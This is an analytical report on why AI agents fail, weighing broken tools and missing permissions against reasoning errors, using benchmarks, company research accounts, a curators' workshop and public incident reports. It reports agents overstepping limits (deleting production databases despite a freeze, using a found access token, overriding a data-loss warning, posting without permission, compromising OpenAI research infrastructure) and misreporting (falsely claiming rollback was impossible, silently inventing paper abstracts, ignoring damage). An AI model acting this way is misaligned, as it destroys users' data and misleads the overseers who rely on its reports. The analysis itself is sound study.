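The designers had checked that each task still had a route to the right answer, so the agent could usually have worked out what it needed by testing the tool or comparing results. By that standard, most of the failures involved poor diagnosis as well as a faulty tool. This fits what Zhao and colleagues found in ordinary coding runs, where successful agents responded to signs of trouble more often than failed ones. One could still class the failures as friction under the broad count, because a hint supplies missing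 information.

The same mix of faults can also make one agent fail while another recovers. In Chen and colleagues' retail tasks, it reduced the success rate of MiniMax-M2.5 from 64.9% to 56.1% and that of the much smaller Qwen3-4B from 56.1% to 15.8%. MiniMax lost more on telecom tasks, where its success rate fell by 20 points. On a separate set of 402 retail tasks, the researchers gave Qwen notes on which faults were usually temporary and which tools could replace each other. Its success rate under faults rose from 20.1% to 36.9% without retraining.

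Under the removal rule, a large share of failures can therefore be attributed to both friction and reasoning. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks with working tools, 50 with faulty tools, and 78 with faulty tools and a correct diagnosis. Repairing the tools would prevent all 40 extra failures, and a correct diagnosis would prevent 28 of them. Friction then accounts for 100% of the extra failures and reasoning for 70%.

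Under the decisive-error rule, annotators would often attribute those 28 failures to reasoning alone, because the agent still had a way to succeed. Fixing the tools could therefore improve results a lot even when annotators attribute few failures to friction, but that improvement wouldn't show that the agents had been reasoning well.

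## Agents at work in companies and research laboratories

Agents doing real work meet obstacles that benchmark designers remove, but companies seldom publish the reasons for their agents' failures. Experts who have graded agents' research by hand mostly fault the agents' judgment, while companies that describe slow or stalled projects mostly blame their data and internal systems. The two groups are often describing different stages of a project.

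### OpenAI's own researchers

In 2026, OpenAI published two accounts of how its researchers use coding agents: *Research acceleration* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. OpenAI sells coding agents, so it was reporting on its own product.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes's *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

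These numbers don't separate friction from reasoning failures, and either could explain the gap between 79% and 25%. Code that serves models has to work with production systems and specialised hardware, so the agents may have lacked access or a good way to test what they wrote. Such code may also be harder to write.

OpenAI's staff offer some hints about why agents fail. People interviewed for the November account criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". In September, however, OpenAI wrote that staff found agents excellent at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Agents at OpenAI therefore seem to fix many problems in their environment as well as run into them. This evidence is anecdotal, and OpenAI is an unusually favourable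 workplace for agents because the people who build them can also repair the tools they use.

The success rates also depend on which tasks OpenAI counted. For the September account, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose a classifier can judge 70 tasks out of 100 and finds that 35 of them succeeded. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate for all 100 tasks could be from 35% to 65%.

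The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. If agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, raising monitoring from a fifth to half of a team's requests increases overall success from 36% to 52%, even if the agents don't improve. Some of the reported gain is probably real, since the models improved a lot over the same months, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents.

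Over the six months before the September account, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An intervention could be granting access to a server or pointing out that the agent had misread the goal. The first would suggest a problem in the environment and the second a reasoning failure, but OpenAI's count combines them. Sorting the interventions by type would probably reveal more about why agents fail than OpenAI's success rates do.

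Another widely reported figure measures activity rather than success. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explains that this means 24.8 hours of running time, added up over many agents working at once, not the output of three extra researchers. An hour spent retrying a broken tool adds as much to the total as an hour of useful work.

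Success rates also leave out work that nobody could start. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. These deliberate restrictions could delay an experiment for weeks without the delay counting as a failed agent task.

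Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair by itself, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. That last step was a permission limit, which a company might well keep even if its agent never made mistakes.

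### Research graded by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to human work. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

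A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the successors to both earlier models. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

Most of the weaknesses Hong describes are in judgment. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Friction in the environment can't easily explain that preference, because a model comparing two pieces of work has both in front of it.

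However, a grader who sees only a thin final report can't tell whether the agent overlooked a good source or a website blocked its access.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the main research question from each of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. Researchers who had written the original paper were asked to grade the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues also read the agents' logs.

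Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, full web access, graphics processors for experiments and $3,000 to spend on model usage. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The environment caused trouble, but it doesn't seem to have caused the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues write that the agents met frequent barriers and resolved all but one. In the tables run, for example, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the fault. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The collaborators, who were AI researchers and policy specialists, had expected much more trouble. Before seeing any results, 9 of the 11 predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors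 they couldn't resolve.

The agents did much worse at interpreting their results. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. It settled on one after five hours because a quick test looked encouraging, and it never tried the other two. The tables agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of a few methods doesn't show that every method must fail.

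These were reasoning failures in the sense used here, because the agents had most of what they needed to do better. Each finished with more than half of its usage budget unused. Each had a subagent that reviewed its drafts as a conference reviewer would. These subagents never recommended acceptance, and their reviews contained many of the objections that the experts later raised. For example, one expert complained that the personas agent had apparently hand-picked the traits it studied, and the agent's subagent had already called those traits "the friendliest possible case".

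The agents responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not redesign the experiments. This was partly because the reviews listed the most damaging objections alongside many trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents also have some excuse, because the automatic reviewer may not have been able to recognise good work. Both papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether it would have rejected anything. Even so, the agents' behaviour resembles that of the agent teams Wang and colleagues studied, which rarely acted on evidence that contradicted their mistakes.

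The one barrier the agents could not overcome was a bug in OpenClaw that crashed their sessions. The researchers changed the harness to restart each crashed session and point the agent back to its files. It did this 14 times in the tables run and 5 times in the personas run, and each time the agent lost some of its accumulated context.

Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts affected the results, because the two runs failed in similar ways despite crashing a different number of times. This is hard to confirm with only two papers. The run with more restarts received the lower score, and lost context could help explain why both agents forgot instructions, such as the nine-page limit. Lost context is a less convincing explanation for abandoning two of three methods after five hours.

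A third run also suggests that the harness was not the main problem. The researchers gave the tables question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent found a better dataset, but its experiments were again too small and its paper contained no novel contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 too quickly, in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas.

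If nobody had patched the bug in the OpenClaw harness, the crashes might well have ended both projects before the agents' judgment could be tested. A company without engineers to fix it could have recorded the same two projects as infrastructure failures. Kirgis and colleagues had also dropped an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, because it couldn't use OpenClaw effectively. They had therefore removed a lot of friction before and during the runs, and the remaining failures came mostly from poor judgment.

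The study covered only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a shorter account of the study, Kapoor and the other core researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace, and that this could influence how they do the research. The collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or became locked into early beliefs, but all three would be reasoning failures rather than friction from the environment.

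The weakness may also be specific to open-ended work. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an agent in OpenClaw built and shipped an iPhone app by itself. That agent got clear feedback because an app either runs or doesn't, whereas the tables agent had no comparable test to show that it had given up on its ideas too soon.

Better feedback doesn't eliminate reasoning failures. On October 6, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including computer-checkable versions of many proofs. According to The Rundown AI, the company revised 14 of the manuscripts the next day and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that relied on it. The sign error is an unusually clear case of faulty reasoning in work a company had already published, but a single error can't show how common such mistakes are.

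### Logs from ordinary users

Most people who use agents are not AI researchers. In April 2026, 37 biological curators, who maintain shared databases of what genes do, took part in a four-hour workshop on using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the agent to search for papers, write short programs and edit diagrams of biological pathways. Carbon, Moxon and colleagues (2026), in *Agents for Everyone*, ran the workshop and then analysed 153 session files containing 5,816 tool calls. They sorted the failures into four types:

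| Type of failure | Events | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 57 | The agent used wrong arguments or got an error |
| Premature termination | 30 | The agent stopped before checking that it had finished |
| Context limit | 13 | The session ran out of room for text |
| Lost state | 1 | The agent lost context after the harness condensed the conversation |

About half of the sessions contained at least one of these events, but that is not a failure rate, because most of the premature terminations came from participants moving to another exercise or closing the window. Tool misuse affected only 1% of calls, and the agent usually corrected itself on the next attempt.

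The categories also mix environment problems with reasoning mistakes. Tool misuse, for example, includes both wrong arguments in tool calls, which are normally the agent's fault, and errors returned by tools, which can happen because a service is down.

The most instructive failure fits none of the four types well. In one exercise, the curators asked the agent to add the abstracts of listed papers to a table. The agent was supposed to fetch them through a connection to PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, but the connection sometimes failed to log in at the start of a session, perhaps because so many people were using it at once. The agent then switched to another service, which cut the results short, and filled in the missing text from its training data without telling anyone. Many of the curators noticed that the plausible abstracts were not the real ones.

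This failure had two causes. With a working login, the agent would probably have copied the real abstracts, so the failure counts as friction under the removal rule. Under the decisive-error rule, it is more likely a reasoning failure, because the agent could have left the cells empty or reported the problem. The organisers might have prevented the harm without repairing the login by using their usual software for checking references automatically. They left it out to keep the workshop simple, expecting the PubMed connection to be enough.

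The workshop also helps explain why users may overestimate friction. Coding agents routinely try a command, get an error and try something else. The harness displayed these errors in red, and many participants thought something had gone seriously wrong because they saw the error but not necessarily the recovery. The invented abstracts produced no error message. The curators caught them because they knew the literature, but users with less expertise might have missed them and remembered only the errors shown in red.

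The harness may have caused some reasoning mistakes. When a session grows too long, Claude Code condenses the older material to make room, which can remove earlier instructions. Carbon and colleagues counted 71 instances of this condensing, affecting 32 of the 37 participants, but the counts don't show how many later mistakes resulted from missing instructions.

These sessions were also more controlled than ordinary work. The participants followed prepared exercises with an instructor, and the agent edited pathways only on a test server. The organisers switched off Claude Code's requests for permission because they thought non-technical users couldn't judge the commands. An agent working on a live database would probably have met more refusals and delays.

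A much larger set of user data covers chats rather than agent runs. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyses over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. All three researchers work for OpenAI or are paid by it. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request required more scientific expertise. More reasoning mistakes on the harder requests could explain this pattern. However, the one-third figure is not a failure rate, because people also ask for changes to good answers and a disappointed user may leave without complaining.

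### Projects that stall before launch

The curators' workshop gives some support to practitioners who say the hard part is getting agents into use. Carbon and colleagues held several test sessions beforehand, and each exposed a problem that would have disrupted the real event. They list 14 barriers, of which only three concern the model: poor responses, invented facts and an overly informal tone. The others include servers running out of memory and an outside database that 40 simultaneous users could overload. Some, such as a scrollbar that kept jumping to the top, affected users but not the agent.

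Several participants said that their institutions' IT restrictions would have prevented them from installing Claude Code, so the organisers ran it on a shared server that participants could reach through a browser. The organisers conclude that building a community's ability to use agents is mainly a problem of access, workflow design and training. They were not selling a platform, but they thank Anthropic for supporting the curators' access to agents.

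Before the workshop, most of the obstacles were outside the model. Once the agents were running, the most serious failure the organisers describe involved both a failed login and invented text.

Companies describe similar work before launch, but the firms that sell the technology often publish these accounts. Lorica cites Tottenham Hotspur, a football club that spent roughly two years consolidating customer records and replacing fragmented systems before it launched an agent to answer fans' questions. That account comes from Salesforce, which sells the platform the club uses. Amazon published a similar account of HEMA, a Dutch retailer that built its assistant on Amazon's service. The assistant relies on a catalogue of HEMA's internal systems that staff had maintained for years.

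Lorica's collection includes a figure from Wood Mackenzie, which found that 88% of its AI proofs of concept had never reached widespread deployment. This is one company's count of its own projects, and it doesn't include the reasons they stopped. A company may drop a project because it can't get the data, the agent makes poor decisions, the cost is too high or the experiment has already answered its question. Wood Mackenzie responded by building a shared platform for its teams, which suggests that it saw infrastructure as a large part of the problem. But this account also appeared on Amazon's website, and the platform runs on an Amazon product. Amazon would have little reason to publish a story about a customer who gave up because the agent reasoned badly.

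The 88% also counts projects rather than runs, so it can't be compared with the shares of friction in failed runs. Logs from widely used agents leave out the stalled projects, regardless of why they stalled. If many stalled because the agents kept making mistakes in early trials, those logs would understate reasoning failures rather than friction.

Even after launch, a company's safeguards can hide agents' mistakes of judgment. Lorica describes agents at Duke Energy that coordinate simulations for electrical grid planning, but engineers check the output and decide how to use it. At DBS Bank, 70 to 80 specialised agents work in sequence to help draft credit memos, and staff are responsible for the final analysis. If an engineer or banker corrects an agent's mistake, the work still gets done, and the company may never record a failure. A broken connection to the bank's records would be harder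 to overlook, because it would stop the memo from being written.

Safeguards can also cause failures. Nick Ung, who works on agents at the ride-hailing company Lyft, warned Lorica that an overly scripted workflow can stop an agent from handling a situation its developers didn't foresee. Lyft sends sensitive fraud or safety cases to people but doesn't prescribe the agent's every step. Under a stricter script, an agent might understand a customer's problem but have no permitted way to solve it. Someone reading the log could easily mistake that failure for poor reasoning.

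Better agents may reduce the work needed before launch. Lovelace, a company that prepares data for AI systems, reports that AI has cut some of its projects from months to days, including the difficult job of matching records across systems. Lovelace has a commercial interest in this claim, but OpenAI and Anthropic have agents that repair infrastructure, which is consistent with it. If the claim holds more widely, some of the problems that companies now blame for stalled projects will depend on how well their agents reason.

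## Incident reports of harm done by agents

When an agent deletes a database or takes down a service, public accounts usually describe both a bad decision and a system that let the agent act on it. In most of the best-documented incidents from 2025 and 2026, the agent had more access than its task required, whereas agents in failed benchmark runs more often had too little. Much of this difference arises because an agent that stops at a refused login does no damage for anyone to report. Incident reports are therefore good evidence of how agents cause harm, but a poor basis for estimating how often it happens.

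### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the production database even though the project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to the live system. The database held live records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

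When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after some queries came back empty. It also told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described the rollback feature. The empty queries are a plausible trigger, but the agent gave that explanation afterwards, and the agent was wrong about the rollback.

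The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". The company then separated the development and production databases. Replit now says its agent cannot modify the production database, but structural changes the agent makes to the development database, such as deleting a table, still reach production when the user publishes the app.

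Wrong data contributed more clearly to an incident at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev (2026) describes using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began creating duplicates of them. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

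While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then decided that deleting everything through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing items one by one, and ran `terraform destroy`. This deleted the live database, which held 2.5 years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon Web Services, which hosted the platform, restored the database 24 hours later.

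The agent's plan would have been reasonable if the state file had listed only the duplicates. But the agent had swapped the files, and it could have checked what the command would delete. Grigorev writes that the incident was "my fault", because he let the agent run destructive commands without reviewing them. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the two websites' infrastructure separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, which exposed the course platform to the later mistake.

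The third deletion began on April 24, 2026, when an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it found that some credentials did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed deletions.

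The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to remove the backups too. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging. Crane, the company's founder, restored a three-month-old backup, but rental companies were already dealing with customers whose bookings they could no longer see.

Crane blames Cursor, whose safety rules the agent ignored, and Railway, whose interface deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. He also writes that every Railway token can do everything, which Railway disputes. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab also blames the agent for treating deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

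These explanations are compatible. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, and so would an agent that asked before deleting anything. Railway's website already let customers undo a deletion within 48 hours, but the interface the agent used did not. Railway has since recovered the data and added the same delay to that interface, which would protect customers even if an agent made the same mistake with the same token.

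### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

The most contested case is a 13-hour outage at AWS in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a *Financial Times* report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes to a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

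Amazon attributes the outage to "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region. The Stack quotes a company statement that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the outage.

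Amazon's explanation covers why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. A person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, but might have chosen a less drastic repair. However, rebuilding an environment is a common way to fix cloud systems. The public accounts omit what the engineers asked for and what problem Kiro found, so nobody outside Amazon can tell how bad the decision was.

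There are also reasons to doubt both accounts, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. The sources described a second incident involving another Amazon coding tool, a claim Amazon called "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

A later episode shows that a company's description of an incident's cause can change before the public sees it. In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages on its shopping site and app. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that, according to CNBC, the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

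### A lost instruction and unrequested advice

Two other incidents seem to have involved no broken tool or refused login. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent in the OpenClaw harness that deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta's superintelligence group. The director had told it to wait for approval and believes the instruction was lost when the agent summarised a long conversation to save space. If so, the harness contributed to what looked like disobedience. The harness could also have enforced the rule by refusing any deletion without recorded consent.

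The second incident happened inside Meta in March 2026. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted flawed advice without permission. When the engineer followed it, unauthorised staff could see large amounts of company data for more than two hours. The agent didn't need access to that data because a person with access carried out its advice.

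| Incident | What the agent was asked | Obstacle or wrong data | What it concluded | Access it held | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Help build an app, with a freeze in force | Empty query results, by its own account | Unclear; it wrote that it had panicked | Could change the live database | Separate test and live data |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Make changes to a cloud system | Not public | Rebuild the environment | An engineer's overly broad role | Second person's approval |
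| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Delete duplicate resources | State file that listed the live system | One Terraform command would be simpler | Could delete the live system | Review of what the command would delete |
| OpenClaw mailbox, 2026 | Wait for approval before deleting | Instruction probably lost in a summary | Unclear; it went ahead | Could delete emails | Enforced approval |
| Meta forum, March 2026 | Analyse a technical question | None reported | A flawed answer | Could post on the forum | Approval to post; check of the advice |
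| PocketOS, April 2026 | Do a routine task in staging | Mismatched credentials | Deletion would affect only staging | Token for the whole account | Confirmation or delay |

### Too much access or too little

In four of the six incidents (Replit, Amazon, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS), the agent clearly had access to more than its task required. The mailbox case is less clear, because the agent may have needed permission to delete emails once the director approved. The permission problems that researchers count in failed benchmark runs are nearly all cases where the agent was denied access. Barke and colleagues, for example, have a category for blocked access but none for excessive access.

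The pattern holds, but partly because of what each kind of record includes. An agent can delete a database only if it has access to it, so every deletion report will involve an agent with enough access to do damage. In a benchmark, too little access can easily make a run fail, while excess access usually does no lasting harm because researchers reset the environment after each run. Excess access does occur in benchmarks, though. In Wang and colleagues' example, the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" had administrator rights it didn't need.

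Neither record shows how companies normally set permissions. Yaron Schneider, a co-founder of the infrastructure company Diagrid, writes in TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures* that the common mistake is to give a connector access to an entire data store instead of only the part it needs. That may be true, but Schneider gives no figures for how often it happens.

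An agent can also have too little access in one place and too much in another. At PocketOS, the credentials for staging didn't work, while the forgotten token gave the agent far too much access. Prisma, which makes database software, describes a similar case, in which the agent also did the damage while getting past an obstacle. A warning about data loss stopped the agent's command, but the error message included the option that would override the warning. The agent used that option, and because a settings file pointed to production, a request to change one field led to the deletion of 87 tables.

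Overly broad permissions are a fault in the environment, but they don't block agents. When Amazon blames access controls for an outage, that doesn't support the claim that broken tools and refused access are what stop agents, because refusing access would have prevented the harm. Companies that respond by narrowing their agents' permissions should expect fewer deletions but more runs that fail for lack of access.

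### How incidents reach a database

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an event must pass to appear in a public database. Someone must detect harm, recognise AI as the cause, record what happened and report it. The report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be within its scope. Dramatic harm to an English-speaking victim who complains publicly is among the most likely to get through. When an agent is refused a login, the event usually fails at the first filter because it does no visible harm.

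A database that accepts only harmful incidents will undercount the failures in which an agent is blocked and gives up, and will overstate the share in which it does harm. The distortion can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs an agent 10,000 times. In 300 runs, a system refuses access and the agent gives up. In one run, the agent finds a stray access token and deletes customers' data. The company's logs would contain 300 failures from too little access and one from too much, but a public database would probably contain only the deletion.

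Harm can also go unrecorded. In the support thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the user johanstivenrengifo reported that he or she asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, and that the agent instead deleted the database and its storage disk and set up empty ones. This resembles the PocketOS deletion, but the complaint is a short post on Railway's own forum.

Some widely reported incidents involved no agent. In October 2026, a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a reality show from a production company's server. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster investigated and found human error and a failed backup. The show still had to be recut.

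Databases can also keep early accounts of an incident that are out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has a machine-written summary that lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such databases don't collect activity logs, system details or information about tools, which an investigator would need to tell a misleading tool result from a bad decision. Operators' accounts often contain more of this information, which is why Grigorev's is more useful than most database entries.

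### A silent failure

In *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing*, Saxton (2026) describes catching a permission error that would probably never have become an incident. Saxton was running a two-week trial of a new search tool in a home system of several agents, and planned to record a set of searches on the first day, repeat them on the last and compare the results. The agents' instructions told them to prefer the new tool and use the old one if necessary. The new tool worked when Saxton called it directly, but the agents didn't have permission to use it.

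On the first day, Saxton ran one job as a scheduled task, with only the permissions that such tasks normally have. The system refused the agent access to the new tool because nobody had added it to the list of tools the agents could use. The old tool was on the list, so every agent would have been refused the new tool and used the old one, as instructed, and the two-week trial would have compared the old tool with itself. The only trace would have been one line in each transcript, and Saxton says nobody reads the transcripts when the output looks fine.

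Adding one line to the permissions fixed the problem. If Saxton had not run that job, even a careful study of failed runs would have missed the error, because each search would have counted as a success. The agents would also have reasoned correctly. One person's home system can't show how common such cases are, but a company that tests a tool by calling it directly could easily make the same mistake.

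### Mechanisms and rates

Incident reports can show that a particular kind of failure happens. The PocketOS case shows that an agent may search for a credential nobody gave it, and the DataTalks.Club case shows that a file swap can make a sensible cleanup destructive. One well-documented example is enough reason for a company to check its tokens and backups.

Collections of incidents can also show which mechanisms recur. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents and attributes 27 to "unchecked authority", where a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or narrower access. Only 72 caused real-world harm, most often data loss (32 cases). Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) rightly separates these two kinds. The Replit deletion destroyed real records, whereas a demonstrated attack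 on Microsoft 365 Copilot showed that data could be stolen but had no documented victim.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classes nearly 60% of reported coding-agent incidents as high or critical in severity and concludes that autonomous agents "rarely fail safely". That percentage applies only to reported incidents, and people seldom report an agent that stops with an error message. The paper also counts 48 incidents of financial loss, mostly from agents that ordered more computing resources than they needed. For the same reason, that count doesn't measure how often agents waste money.

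The best-known cases aren't typical even of reported incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits involving damage to files. Agents overwrote or altered files somewhat more often than they deleted them (44% against 39%). In reports where the agent's reaction was known, it apologised in 21% and carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%. A corrupted file is harder to notice than a missing database, so the true share of damage that agents don't acknowledge is probably even higher.

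Trends are also hard to interpret. In the catalogue of 199 incidents, those without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but companies also used many more of them, and reporters may have looked harder for incidents. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), incident data typically reflects "reporting behaviour more than occurrence".

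Researchers can't calculate a rate from the number of incidents alone, because they also need a denominator. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates P(F), the probability that a system fails, from P(H | F, A), the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation. Incident reports cover cases in which a system failed and the failure caused harm. To estimate the two probabilities separately, researchers would need test data or companies' own logs, including near misses that someone caught in time. Aviation has a confidential system for reporting near misses, but a similar system for agents would include refused logins or silent fallbacks only if companies decided to record events that caused no harm.

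## What the mix of failures means for capability forecasts

If the practitioners are right that broken tools, scattered data and missing permissions stop agents more often than poor reasoning does, two opposite forecasts are possible. Agents could become much more useful as soon as companies fix those problems, because the models are already good enough. Or adoption could be slow however good the models become, because a better model doesn't repair a company's systems.

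### Rapid gains or slow adoption

OpenAI leaned towards the first forecast when it launched Frontier to remove obstacles outside the model. Todd (2026) defends a related view in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In March 2025, Todd had argued that four things would keep driving progress through 2028: initial training, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and better harnesses. Todd writes that all four have worked so far. Only the fourth concerns an agent's surroundings, so the forecast depends on better models as well as better software around them, and it could hold even if friction isn't the main obstacle.

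Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are probably the best-known defenders of the second forecast. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it improves fast. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which they wrote with colleagues, makes a narrower argument about AI research using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Under this law, the part of a job that stays slow limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The same reasoning applies inside a company. If 60 days of a 100-day project go on getting access to data and waiting for approvals, the project will still take just over 60 days even if agents do the rest a hundred times faster.

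The disagreement is mostly about how quickly anyone can remove the obstacles in agents' environments. A shared platform might fix the same login problem for thousands of companies at once, but only a company's own staff can sort out its undocumented approval process. OpenAI's researchers have found that agents can do some of the repairs themselves, which favours the first forecast, but a company may not want an agent to widen its own permissions.

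### A 20-step task

A simple model shows how much each kind of repair could achieve. Suppose a task takes *n* steps. At each step, the agent has a chance *f* of meeting friction that ends the run and a chance *r* of making a reasoning error that ends it. The agent succeeds only if it gets through every step:

success = ((1 − f) × (1 − r))^n

With 20 steps, a 1% chance of fatal friction and a 2% chance of a fatal reasoning error, success is about 55%. These rates are invented, but they make it easy to compare repairs:

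| Fatal friction per step | Fatal reasoning error per step | Success over 20 steps | Friction's share of the risk | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 55% | 33% | 23 steps |
| None | 2% | 67% | None | 34 steps |
| 1% | 0.2% | 79% | 83% | 58 steps |
| 1% | None | 82% | 100% | 69 steps |
| None | 0.2% | 96% | None | 346 steps |

Removing all friction raises success from 55% to 67%. Cutting reasoning errors to a tenth raises it to 79%, but friction then accounts for about five sixths of the remaining risk of failure instead of a third. An agent that made no reasoning errors would still fail half the time on tasks of about 69 steps, which illustrates the slow-adoption forecast on a small scale.

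The table is also consistent with the rapid-gains forecast. Removing friction adds 12 percentage points for the weaker agent and 17 for the stronger one. So the same repair can help more as models improve, and a company that fixes its systems late may see a larger jump than one that fixed them early.

The last column is relevant to forecasters who extrapolate from benchmarks. If an agent's reasoning error rate falls to a tenth of its current level, the task length it can manage on a benchmark with no friction rises tenfold, from 34 steps to 346. In an environment with 1% friction, the same improvement raises it only two and a half times, from 23 steps to 58.

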